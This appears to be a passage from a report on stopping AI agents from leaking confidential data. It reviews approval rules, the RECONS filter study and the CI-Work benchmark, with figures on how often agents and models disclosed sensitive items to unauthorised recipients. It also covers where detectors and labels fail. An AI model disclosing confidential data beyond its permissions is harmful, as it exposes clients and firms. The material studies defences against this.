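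The approval load excludes requests in tasks that the agent fails to complete, so the total number of interruptions could be higher. It is also calculated as if a person would approve every action in a completed task, and the labels are assumed to be correct. The rules for sending data are looser than the consulting firm would want. The agent may send a message without approval if every recipient is a permitted reader, or if it has read nothing untrusted. An agent that mistakenly decided to email a confidential contract to an outsider could do so without approval if no untrusted text had influenced it. To prevent this, the firm would have to check the recipients in every case.

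If a detector supplied the labels, a low approval load could also be misleading. False alarms add approval requests, but when the detector misses a sensitive file, the agent can send its contents without asking. The firm might then think that a detector with poor recall had made its agent more independent.

### A detector between agents

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested a detector inside working agent systems, using 485 scenarios in which several agents share a corporate, financial, medical or legal task. Even without an attack, an agent that legitimately knows a client's account number, for example, may pass it to another agent that has no permission to see it.

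The first tests ran every scenario without a filter in six arrangements of two to ten agents. The share of scenarios with at least one unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but in the larger arrangements, data reached agents outside the original pair in 34.4–52.2% of scenarios. The leakage rate also varied with the software that connects the agents. With the same model and tasks, it ranged from 0.29% to 43.38% across eight agent frameworks, so a firm can't assume that a rate measured in one system applies to another.

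Their filter, RECONS, checks information in three steps:

1. **Detect.** Patterns and named-entity models look for items such as names and account numbers. A language model looks for facts with no fixed form, such as a pending lawsuit.
2. **Decide.** If the filter can identify the recipient, it checks whether that agent may receive the item. Otherwise it uses a general list of permitted items.
3. **Transform.** It lets permitted items through and changes the others. It encrypts numbers in a way that keeps their format, replaces names with pseudonyms, and rewrites or removes other sensitive text.

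The scenarios supply the correct permissions, so the experiment doesn't test whether an organisation's access rules are right. But the detector has to find the sensitive items itself, so its errors affect the results.

Ogundoyin and Ikram developed the filter on 80 scenarios and kept the other 405 for the final test. The table shows the detector's recall on the 80 scenarios before tuning and the share of unauthorised items that remained exposed in the final test.

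| Kind of item | Examples | Recall before tuning | Still exposed in final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive because of its value | Names, addresses | 85.0% | 17.6% |
| Has a recognisable format | Account numbers, dates of birth | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Sensitive because of its meaning | Diagnoses, legal strategy | 36.0% | 55.7% |

Tuning raised overall recall only from 62.9% to 66.7%, although it fixed some individual gaps. For example, a new rule raised recall on local phone numbers from 19.6% to 99.3%. Before tuning, the detector found 85.3% of formatted items in messages between agents but only 39.2% of those in the inputs agents passed to tools, which often contain a value with little text around it. This is a serious weakness in a limit that relies on the detector, because agents do much of their work through tools.

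The detector also raised many false alarms. An automatic check measured its precision before tuning at 15.7%, but the check tracked only certain sensitive items and counted any others the detector flagged as errors. Ogundoyin and Ikram read 40 of these supposed errors and found that 35% contained other sensitive data. If the same share held for all the supposed errors, precision would be about 45%. Some of the real errors were trivial, such as treating the agent names "A1" and "A2" as personal data.

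The patterns and named-entity models alone produced the 36.0% recall for items that are sensitive because of their meaning. Ogundoyin and Ikram tested the language model on just 60 examples, and it found 39 of the 40 sensitive ones and flagged none of the 20 harmless ones. With only 20 harmless examples, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. The near-perfect recall is also hard to reconcile with the final test, in which more than half of the items that are sensitive because of their meaning remained exposed. One likely reason is that the language model does not check the inputs and outputs of tools.

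### What remained exposed

The final test contained 34,581 occurrences of items a filter should have hidden and 303 of items it should have let through. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared RECONS with a filter based on Presidio and with blanket redaction, which removes everything the detector flags, regardless of the recipient.

| Filter | Unauthorised items still exposed | Permitted items kept |
|---|---|---|
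| None | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS exposed slightly more unauthorised data than blanket redaction but kept far more of what the agents were allowed to share. Presidio did worse than RECONS on both measures.

The detector missed 9,657 (95.5%) of the 10,116 items that RECONS left exposed. It found another 452, but the filter could not identify their recipient. The other seven remained exposed after the filter tried to change them. Even if every later step had been perfect, 27.9% of the unauthorised items would still have been exposed (9,657 ÷ 34,581). Blanket redaction has nearly the same exposure because it can't remove what the detector misses.

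The figures for permitted items are much weaker evidence, because there were only 303 such items and the difference between RECONS and blanket redaction comes from ten scenarios. Ogundoyin and Ikram also do not explain why the figure with no filter is 0.0%, even though permitted items should get through when nothing removes them.

The paper's other comparisons suggest that checking the recipient contributed little to the result. A version that used a fixed list of permitted items, regardless of recipient, kept all 303 permitted items and left 29.81% of the unauthorised ones exposed. Checking the recipient hid about 190 more unauthorised items but also removed about 18 permitted ones. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction came simply from having a list of permitted items. Checking the recipient could matter more in a firm where agents have more information that they may share with some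 colleagues but not others.

They also tried a stricter rule, which hid an item if its recipient could pass it on to someone without permission. In the development scenarios, this would have hidden 14 of 17 permitted items. Like the strictest-label rule, it blocked much of the legitimate work because it accounted for every possible flow.

The true exposure could be higher than 29.25%, because the language model that helps RECONS detect sensitive text also helped measure what remained exposed. If the model misses a paraphrase of a client's legal strategy, for example, the paraphrase could get past the filter and also go uncounted.

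### Agents that judge sensitivity themselves

An agent could also decide for itself what to withhold, without labels or a separate detector. Fu and colleagues tested this with CI-Work, their benchmark based on contextual integrity. In each of 125 invented workplace cases, an agent searches emails, chats and other records, then writes to a manager, colleague or outsider. The records normally contain four items that the recipient needs and four that the agent should withhold, such as the lowest price a negotiator would accept.

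The table shows four of the nine models tested.

| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Cases with any disclosure | Necessary items sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least sensitive information, partly because it sent the least information overall, leaving out almost half of what the recipient needed. Models that sent more of the necessary items also tended to disclose more sensitive ones. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

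GPT-5's disclosures clustered in certain cases, as detector misses do. If it had disclosed each sensitive item independently at its average rate of 11.2%, about 38% of cases would have contained at least one disclosure (1 − 0.888⁴). The actual figure was 27.8%.

When the user made an ordinary request, listing useful sources without first removing sensitive ones, the share of cases in which GPT-5 disclosed sensitive information nearly doubled. It also sent less of the necessary information. Telling it to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of cases with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also reduced the share of necessary items it sent from 93.0% to 81.0%. When asked to consider whether each item suited the recipient, it disclosed sensitive information in 22.1% of cases and sent 84.9% of the necessary items. A firm that relied on these instructions alone would still have a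 disclosure in more than a fifth of such cases.

The CI-Work benchmark specifies in advance which items are necessary and which are sensitive, so it doesn't measure a detector's recall. An agent may recognise a price limit as sensitive and still send it because the user asked for a thorough answer. The benchmark also keeps the two groups separate, but a sentence in a real email can be both.

### Labels from the source or from the content

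The consulting firm could label a file by where it came from and who may open it, or by what a detector finds in it.

Source-based labels work best when people have set access carefully. If only four people can open a merger folder, software can label every file in it as readable only by those four. This works for scanned contracts, encrypted files and plans with no keywords that mark them as sensitive. The policy engine can also use these labels to determine who may receive the information, which is rarely stated in a file's text.

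These labels are wrong wherever the access settings are wrong. If every employee can open a sensitive file, as Cyera often found, a label copied from those settings would let the agent send it to any colleague. If someone pastes the merger price into a new file in an open folder, the file gets the folder's loose label. Labels can also be too strict, since a lunch menu saved in the merger folder becomes as restricted as the merger plan.

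Content-based labels can correct some of these mistakes. A detector can find card numbers in an open folder, and if it marks the exact passages, the agent can use the rest of the file. Detectors work best on data with a clear definition and format. They most often miss information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as legal strategy, which may be where the firm has the most to lose.

Using both kinds of label can work better than using only one, depending on how the firm combines them. Suppose the source rule blocks 70% of sensitive files and 10% of harmless ones, the detector blocks 90% of sensitive files and 2% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

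| Rule | Sensitive files blocked | Harmless files blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Source only | 70% | 10% |
| Detector only | 90% | 2% |
| Block if either flags the file | 97% | 11.8% |
| Block only if both flag the file | 63% | 0.2% |

In the third row, the detector can only add restrictions to the source rule, so a miss leaves the file no more exposed than under the source rule alone, and a false alarm blocks some work. In the fourth row, the detector can lift restrictions, so each miss can release a file that the source rule had protected. Costa and colleagues warned about this use of detectors.

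The 97% would be lower if both methods missed the same files, such as an unsigned merger plan in an open folder. If the source rule also missed every file the detector missed, using both would block only 90%. The firm can measure this overlap on the files its reviewers have already judged. It could then let the detector add restrictions automatically but require a person to approve removing them.
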